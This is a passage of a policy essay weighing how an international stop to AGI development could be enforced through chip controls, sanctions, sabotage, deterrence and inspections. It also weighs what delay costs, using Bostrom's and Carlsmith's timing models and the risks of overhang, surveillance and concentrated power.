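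Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point if the aim is to stop superintelligence everywhere. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

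### Inducements, chip controls and sanctions

The easiest way to deal with a reluctant state is to offer it benefits for joining. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to nuclear power. Such an offer could persuade a country with no realistic chance of building superintelligence, but it would appeal much less to a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

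Chip controls can slow a state that turns down the offer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The restrictions seem to have had some effect, since Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was a lack of advanced chips, not money. A few months later, DeepSeek still released a model nearly as good as the best American models. Smuggling and efficient methods weaken the controls, so the controls are better at delaying a determined state than at stopping it.

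Export controls also cost money and invite retaliation. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government restricted exports of one type of chip. That October, China announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need, and suspended them only after Presidents Trump and Xi met. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A coalition that wanted to use export controls to enforce a ban would have to keep its own members from making similar deals.

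China has good reason to see the existing controls as an attempt to win the race, because no promise of Chinese restraint would lift them. Sanders's data centre bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from the dangers of AI. A country could regain access by passing such laws, so it would have more reason to stop developing AGI than it has under the existing controls.

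Broader sanctions can cut off a country's banks and trade and stop its officials from travelling. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied about 200 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and judged about a third at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Sanctions tend to work better for modest demands than for large ones, and giving up AGI could be a very large demand. But both counts give too little weight to threats that worked, because a government that backs down early is never sanctioned.

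### Sabotage and airstrikes

The treaty's enforcement measures start with chip controls, sanctions and visa bans, and end with disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents an earlier draft whose possible responses include destroying infrastructure.

Under the treaty text, members can take "protective actions", which can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They can use these against a state that never signed, as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any protective action must be proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is gone. Members may not use it as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government.

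These clauses are most useful against a small state that the United States and China both oppose. If one of those two broke the treaty, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power, and attacking one would be dangerous whatever the treaty said.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known case for military strikes in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He meant the risk of retaliation, though some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes on data centres.

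Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explained the position more fully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They again propose a treaty that places chips under international monitoring. If a state builds an unmonitored data centre, they write, other states should first tell it that they are afraid and ask it to stop. They should then warn that they will destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing, and follow through even if the state threatens nuclear retaliation.

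The book takes more care than the article to keep the target from mistaking the warning for a bid for power. But both accept the same risk because their authors are nearly certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10% could support the treaty and still reject a strike on a nuclear-armed state.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

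In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a scheme that needs no treaty to begin. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, so rival states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state that control. No state would try if it expected the sabotage to succeed.

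A rival might begin by spying, then have insiders secretly spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and eventually let one another inspect AI projects.

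MAIM is narrower than a ban on AGI. It would let every country keep developing and using AI as long as none seemed to be seeking dominance. Two states advancing at the same pace could both reach AGI without either having a clear reason to attack the other.

Most criticism concerns whether a state would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals might miss a breakthrough, especially one from better algorithms, or might attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, objects that MAIM lacks a clear red line. AI improves gradually, and a state that waits for unmistakable proof of danger may wait too long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence.

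Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign intelligence, and that states can agree on clearer red lines over time, starting with AI that carries out AI research by itself. Nuclear deterrence also began with a good deal of ambiguity.

The reply is more convincing about missed projects than about false alarms. Spies who learn that a company has automated much of its research may still be unable to tell whether it is a month or three years from superintelligence. If the chance of a false alarm leading to an attack were 2% a year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Red lines that a rival can check would lower the yearly risk, but checking them requires the sort of inspections that a treaty would provide.

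Nuclear deterrence is also easier than deterrence by sabotage. A state that threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack needs only enough surviving weapons to do terrible damage, while one that threatens to sabotage superintelligence has to disable every project that matters before any of them succeeds. If one backup copy of a model survives in a bunker, the attacker may have started a war and delayed the project by only a few weeks.

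### What governments have agreed so far

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A year later, Trump told the Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Roll Call, he said the United States was far ahead of China in superintelligence and would stay there. He had also decided to call all AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", so an American statement about superintelligence may refer to ordinary AI.

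After Xi visited Washington that week, the United States nevertheless announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this in written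 statements from the talks. Neither leader announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres, so there is nothing to enforce yet.

Sanders compares the task with Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors watch them being destroyed. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between hostile governments, but both sides already knew what the weapons could do and were able to count them.

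In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat the warnings of company heads as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lawyers could build on existing law. According to Just Security, general rules of international law apply to new technologies, and the International Court of Justice has applied the prohibition on force to all kinds of weapons. States also have a long-established duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm foreign countries. A government that ignored a dangerous private project could breach that duty even without an AI treaty.

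The general rules of international law don't limit training or provide for inspections, and a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The Security Council can impose sanctions on any country, but the United States and China can each veto them. The prohibition on force also protects a state that builds AGI from those who want to bomb it. A permanent institution could at least check the facts before anyone acted. In July 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution. A speech by Trump suggests the United States would be hard to persuade.

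### What force and inspections achieved against nuclear weapons

Governments have used nearly all of these measures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The results vary greatly:

| Measure | Delay to a nuclear program | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and threats of sanctions since 1970 | Decades in several countries, little in North Korea | Few from inspections; unclear for sanctions | About €150 million a year for inspections |
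| Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed, possibly negative | 11 | Small for a military operation |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | None, because Iraq had no active program | Roughly 200,000 to 460,000, possibly more | About $1.8 trillion for the United States |
| Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, about 2009–2010 | None to two years | None known | Secret |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | About 1,100 in Iran and 30 in Israel | Perhaps $6 billion for Israel alone |

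Inspections and the threat of sanctions have the best record of enforcing a ban on states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries never wanted the bomb or relied on an ally's. But South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons work under American pressure in the 1970s. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that when sanctions have succeeded, it has mostly been because the threat alone deterred countries that depended on the United States. North Korea, which depended on the United States for very little, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

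Sanctions, once imposed, can do great harm. Those on Iraq after 1990 helped keep it from rebuilding its weapons programs, but they also clearly impoverished Iraqis, and nobody has a reliable count of how many they killed. For years people blamed them for the deaths of 500,000 children, but Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli found in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the survey behind that figure.

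Sanctions also helped bring Iran to an agreement in 2015. In return for relief, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. The time it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

The strike on Osirak shows how hard it is to measure a delay. Israel destroyed the reactor before Iraq could start it, and admirers of the raid credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb in the 1980s. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to begin a much more determined program in secret. Thousands of people were working on the program by the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and it ended only with the war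 and the inspections that followed.

In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons that no longer existed. American inspectors who searched afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. A coalition enforcing an AI ban could make the same mistake, especially since a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. Estimates of the deaths in Iraq vary with what is counted. Iraq Body Count, which adds up reported killings of civilians, gives a lower toll than a 2013 household survey that estimated all excess deaths up to 2011, with a very wide margin of error. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated American spending on the war, including operations in Syria.

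Stuxnet, a computer worm that was almost certainly American and Israeli, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by making them spin until they broke. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka studied the inspectors' figures, found that Iran's enrichment had continued to grow, and doubted that the worm had achieved much. It also spread beyond its target and infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise kill few people but delay the project only briefly.

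Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three sites nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The strikes damaged Iran's equipment but also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again in 2026, so the figures for June 2025 understate the total losses from trying to stop Iran by force.

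### How chips differ from fissile material

In some ways, AI chips are easier to control than uranium because few factories make them. Iran can build its own centrifuges after an attack, but most countries could not replace destroyed chips without buying or smuggling them. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while enriched uranium lasts indefinitely. A chip embargo would therefore weaken a country's existing projects over time.

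The main disadvantage compared with enforcing a nuclear ban is that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. Inspectors can also find traces of enriched uranium in dust years after someone has cleaned a building, whereas a chip leaves no such trace of what it computed. Bombing can destroy a reactor but not a model that its owners have already copied elsewhere, so an attacker would usually have to strike before training finished.

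Nuclear inspectors benefit from a gap between peaceful and military uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Scher notes that AI has no comparable gap, because a more powerful system is both more useful and more dangerous. Private companies also do most AI development, and many people don't yet see it as dangerous.

Much more money is at stake than in some earlier bans. Scher contrasts the market for CFCs, the chemicals that countries phased out to protect the ozone layer, at about $10 billion, with Nvidia's market value of about $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares sales with share value, but Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were still about $130 billion, 13 times the CFC market.

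He also suggests that an AI ban might need less enforcement because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owner too. This danger would not deter a government that trusted its own engineers to control the system, and a coalition would have to confront that government.

That coalition would also have to act faster than governments did over Iran. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions on Iran until December 2006. In that time, a hidden site with 1% of a frontier developer's compute could catch up with today's frontier. Members would have to agree, before finding a violation, on what evidence would justify each response.

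## What delay costs, however it is brought about

If every developer chose to stop work on AGI, people would wait longer for whatever AGI could have done for them, and some would die waiting. This would be true even though nobody was fined or lost a data centre to a cyberattack. A ban enforced by airstrikes would delay the same benefits, and the airstrikes would do further harm. Force affects the harm from delay only by changing how long the delay lasts. Someone who opposes a ban because it would postpone cures for disease therefore has the same reason to oppose a voluntary stop of equal length.

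### Bostrom's case for short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

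In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations to other work. He warns that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Building it then raises average life expectancy if

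(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%.

This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, it would be about 44%. Someone with 40 good years ahead could also reasonably refuse to swap them for a 3% chance of 1,400.

Bostrom's main model adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* the rate at which that risk falls. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live another

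E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest with a delay of

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

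Behind the formula is a simple comparison. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year who would have lived if an earlier launch had succeeded. People should wait until the gain in safety no longer outweighs those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
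|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Even a 99% starting risk justifies less than five years of delay if the risk halves every year. The first year of waiting removes about 50 percentage points of risk, far more than the 2.5% chance of dying during that year. After five years the risk is about 3%, so a sixth year would remove only 1.5 points, which is less than the chance of dying. A high starting risk is a strong reason to wait, but the length of the wait depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety research to make very little progress with current methods, so they can want a delay of decades and still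 accept Bostrom's arithmetic.

Bostrom also thinks a pause would usually do the most good just after AGI exists, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the system they are worried about. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. In many scenarios he would speed up the work before AGI to reach the period of fast safety research sooner.

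Bostrom's reasoning implies that a ban on large training runs today would come too early. But Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, which is a reason to doubt that. Bostrom's plan also requires developers to recognise the right moment to stop and be able to stop then. If AI speeds up its own development, they may have only months to recognise that moment, and may have no agreement ready to sign.

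People would not all want the same delay. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not survive until a late one, while a healthy child has more time to wait. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects to the narrow focus on people alive today and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent". He is 58, so under the model, he would have more reason than most to want an early launch.

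### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that delay has a downside and that the speed of safety progress matters most. But he thinks the death rate Bostrom uses is too high, and he wants to count future generations.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, which is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, supports the lower rate. His 2.5% spreads deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life, which treats children and old people as equally likely to die this year. Most people alive today will survive a delay of a few years, so 0.75% is the better figure for short delays. It becomes too low for long delays, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

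Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at risk. Delaying AI also carries a risk, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. He puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, somewhat above the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% for non-AI risks. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile for someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. The reduction would have to exceed about 0.75 points for someone who cares only about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

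In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if we count everyone who might ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Carlsmith also criticises some of his own allies, who favour restraint even if the risk is 1% or less, or until somebody formally proves that AI is safe. When little risk is left, another year of delay can't remove much, while the other dangers continue. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighed AI against other threats to humanity as a whole, and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

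### A worked example

Suppose that AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers launched it now, and that safety research halves this risk every five years. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. After *t* years of delay the risk is 20 × 2^(−*t*/5) percent, and over the following year it falls by

20 × 2^(−*t*/5) × (1 − 2^(−1/5)) ≈ 2.59 × 2^(−*t*/5) percentage points.

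This equals 0.75 points when *t* = 5 × log₂(2.59/0.75) ≈ 8.9 years, and 0.1 points when *t* = 5 × log₂(2.59/0.1) ≈ 23.5 years.

| Years of delay so far | Remaining AI risk | Fall over the next year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.59 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 8 | 6.6% | 0.85 |
| 9 | 5.7% | 0.74 |
| 15 | 2.5% | 0.32 |
| 23 | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| 24 | 0.7% | 0.09 |

Delay therefore benefits people alive today for about nine years, and humanity's long-term survival for about twenty-three. During a nine-year delay, about 540 million people would die of ordinary causes, but the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall by 14 percentage points, equivalent to saving about 1.1 billion people alive today.

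Bostrom's formula gives a recommended delay of only 2.2 years in this example. With a death rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5%, the recommended delay is about 10.5 years. That is slightly more than nine because the formula also includes the chance that an early launch would have failed. The choice of death rate therefore changes the recommended delay by about eight years, without counting future generations.

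The example assumes that a successful launch would immediately end both ordinary deaths and all other existential risks. If superintelligence removed half of the other existential risks, a year of delay would have to reduce AI risk by only 0.05 points, and delay would be worthwhile for five years longer. If new bioweapons doubled those risks in the meantime, delay would be worthwhile for five years less. The example also assumes that the stop works everywhere, does no harm of its own and ends when it should.

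That last assumption may be the weakest. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent by default. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer a later launch.

If safety research makes no progress, delay doesn't make AI any less dangerous. After a ten-year delay, about 7.5% of the people now alive would have died, and other dangers would have had a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The only real choice would be to accept the 20% risk of building superintelligence or never build it. Never building it also carries risk, but at 0.1% a year the other dangers would take about 220 years to add up to 20%.

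A badly designed ban could slow progress on safety by stopping safety research along with everything else. When progress is slow, the two moral views also lead to very different conclusions. If the risk halved only every 50 years, the first year of delay would reduce it by 0.28 percentage points. That is too little to justify any delay for the sake of people alive today, but someone concerned with humanity's survival would want to wait about 73 years.

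Nobody knows which of these cases applies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and that a regulator would have to write the rules before finding out. This is a reason to review a stop regularly and extend it only while the research is producing results.

### Lost cures and slower growth

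Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about medicine, each year of delay would lead to about a year's worth of preventable deaths. This holds even if trials and distribution take a decade, because the delay postpones the whole process. In that case, the people who die because of the delay are those who fall ill in the last year before the cure arrives.

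Amodei's forecast could easily be too optimistic, and he runs a company that sells AI. But he wants to slow down even though he believes the forecast. Adding the lost cures to the results of Bostrom's model would count them twice, since the model already includes them as the reason superintelligence would lengthen lives.

A stop can allow some medical progress to continue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave drug discovery research alone and let officials make exceptions for large medical models. Aguirre hopes that specialised "tool AI" could provide most of the benefits of general, autonomous systems without their dangers. Carlsmith suspects that we would lose more by giving up those systems than Aguirre expects.

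The economic loss lasts longer than the delay. Suppose AGI would raise the world's growth rate from 3% to 5% a year. A one-year delay would then leave income about 2% lower in every later year. The total loss would be enormous, but people would still be richer than they are now, unlike those who died waiting for a cure or anyone after an AI catastrophe.

### Halting training and withdrawing models

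People would lose much less from a halt to new training than from the withdrawal of existing models. Under a halt, a programmer would keep her coding assistant and a hospital its diagnostic software, and they would miss only the improvements that new models would have brought. Companies could also keep learning to use the models they have, so productivity might keep rising for years. If governments withdrew those models, people would lose benefits they already enjoy, and many firms would have to reorganize their work.

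Halting training and withdrawing existing models also remove different dangers. Gan distinguishes the risk of creating a stronger system, which arises with each advance, from the risk of having a system in use, which grows every month. A training halt stops only the first kind of risk. Criminals could still use existing models for cyberattacks, for example. Withdrawal would reduce the second kind too, though nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

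Gan's paper estimates what customers would lose if a developer reassigned its computing power to safety research. Its scenario uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions, including a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. In the version of one plan with the smallest loss, the developer devotes all its compute to safety for 7.5 months and then resumes development, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research turns out to be much less productive, they lose 13% under a longer version of the plan, including everything they would have received in the first two years, and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. A less strict rule would move only the compute used for capability research to safety, so customers could keep using the current models throughout.

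### What investors and lenders could lose

A developer that orders chips and builds data centres is betting that AI will keep improving. If development stopped, the developer would still have to pay for the chips and buildings and repay any loans, without the revenue it had expected from future models.

A stop would not wipe out the whole investment. Developers could cancel some orders or use the buildings for something else. Data centres could also keep earning money by running existing models, which is another reason a training halt would cost less than a withdrawal. But a company that borrowed expecting rapid growth might be unable to repay its debts by selling models that no longer improve.

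Stopping AGI development could harm people who have nothing to do with AI. If AI companies couldn't repay their loans, the banks and pension funds that lent to them would lose money. A wave of defaults could cause a recession, in which people would lose their jobs whether the stop was voluntary or forced.

The same losses could occur without a stop if AI failed to deliver the profits investors expect. Shareholders might never have earned some of the profits they would lose in a stop. If companies keep borrowing, a late stop would do more financial damage than an early one.

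Governments could soften the shock by announcing a stop well in advance, so that companies could cancel orders and banks could set money aside. But developers would then have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the deadline. Governments could avoid this by capping the size of training runs immediately and phasing in the limits on new data centres.

### Could a stop lead to a sudden jump?

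Some critics argue that a stop would only store up progress and release it all at once. They call the unused potential an "overhang". *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post by a sceptic of this argument, describes a scenario in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips continue to improve. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities leap until they return to the earlier trend.

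The size of the jump depends on what the ban covers. Suppose it stops only large training runs, while the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. After five years, developers could train models with the equivalent of about 24,000 times as much compute (2.5⁵ × 3⁵). If the ban also froze the supply of chips and slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the figure would be about 8 times (1.5⁵).

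Without a ban, developers would have gained the same 24,000-fold increase over five years, so the danger lies in getting it all at once. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, warns that one or a few AIs could suddenly become far more capable than the rest and concentrate immense power in their hands. Safety researchers would also have spent the pause studying weak models, with no intermediate ones to learn from. In Bostrom's most extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody can control them.

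A jump this large is less likely for several reasons. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would probably make fewer. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that impressive new systems attract researchers to the field. Without such systems, progress would slow, and AI would be less likely to return to its old trend after the ban. Developers would also need time to raise money for larger training runs and to carry them out.

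The post on other technologies concludes that overhangs are uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after a gap but did not keep up the pace, and the US Navy may have done something similar between the world wars. This is only modest evidence about AI, because few technologies have been banned while their main ingredients kept getting cheaper.

Extra computing power could even make development safer after a stop. In Gan's scenario, available compute quadruples each year, so a developer that resumes a year late can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It can spend much of the rest on safety research.

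No company would keep to the old schedule if its rivals used all their new chips to race ahead, so somebody would have to limit the pace after the stop as well as during it. The safety standards that Carlsmith favours would do this, because they would apply at every new stage of development. The jump is therefore most dangerous if the stop collapses, for example because one country withdraws and the others rush to catch up.

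## The added costs of force: surveillance, concentrated power and war

Many opponents of a forced stop agree that AGI could be catastrophic. They object that enforcement would create comparable dangers, because somebody would have to watch for forbidden work, hold the power to end it and threaten anyone who carried on. These dangers would add to whatever people lose through delay, and their size would depend on who enforces the stop, how severely and for how long.

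### Surveillance that has to spread

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, a 2023 essay, makes the best-known case that a lasting ban would need extreme surveillance. (He is a different writer from Peter Barnett, who helped draft the treaty.) In outline:

1. Training a dangerous AI system takes less and less compute.
2. A ban holds only while officials can find every project large enough to train one.
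3. Officials must therefore watch ever smaller projects, and eventually private computers and conversations between researchers.
4. Monitoring on that scale would do lasting harm to free societies.
5. So a ban that lasts long enough will do lasting harm.

He estimated that 10²⁴ operations, later the cap in the draft treaty, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much compute cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a worldwide ban that made chips ten times as expensive might hold for only a decade. Stopping research on better algorithms would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

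To show what such a state might look like, he quotes Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about how civilisation could survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, governments could watch the whole world continuously for less than 1% of world GDP. At that rate, watching today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year.

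The $140 figure is an assumption about future prices, and nobody has tried to build the system. But it suggests that cost would not prevent total surveillance for long, particularly since Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing crime. The main harm would be political, because despots could put down rebellions more easily, people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and everyone else might become more guarded. Bostrom took no position on whether the protection would be worth these harms.

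At present, though, policing frontier training doesn't require watching 8 billion people. Most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If a leading developer owns 15% of the world's chips, the remaining 1.5% equals a tenth of its stock. A project that gathered all of those chips could match the halted frontier in about two years if the compute needed to reach that level fell threefold a year. In practice, those chips would be spread among many owners.

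Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of stopping dangerous projects for at least a few years by controlling compute alone. He would find it much harder to accept the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms, saying it "quickly becomes extremely scary". This supports a limited version of Matthew Barnett's conclusion, in which surveillance is a serious objection to a ban meant to last for decades but a weak one to three years of inspecting data centres.

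The panopticon also wouldn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is when states themselves are the danger. Bostrom points out that a state's ability to watch its own citizens doesn't help in that case. The United States, for example, couldn't rely on China's domestic surveillance to reveal a Chinese government project.

But even a fairly mild regime could reduce privacy. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would ban open-weight models, which people can download and run without a company seeing their conversations. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects to this ban and compares such models to strong encryption. Few people need encryption, but because many use it, governments can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes to need it can switch to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan would still work without the ban. He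 also expected worse surveillance without a deal, since fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it.

### Who would control the chips

An adviser to the US government on chip export controls, thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, worries less about what enforcers would see than about what they could do:

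1. To enforce a worldwide ban, somebody has to control the supply and use of AI chips.
2. AI chips are useful for so many things that whoever controls them gains great power.
3. The holders of that power may abuse it or make it permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening.
4. A permanent tyranny could be worse than having no future at all.
5. A forced slowdown may therefore increase the risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

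Controlling AI chips could require more intrusive surveillance than controlling uranium, which supporters of chip controls often cite as something governments already control without becoming tyrannical. Uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can prevent bomb-making without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips, however, directly perform many kinds of work. The adviser spent months looking for a technique that would detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

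That is a strong objection to a regime that approves or forbids individual computations. It is weaker against one that only counts chips or limits cluster size, because inspectors can do this without reading anybody's data. The adviser also accepts some export controls and checks on chip buyers, and warns that stricter controls carry greater risks.

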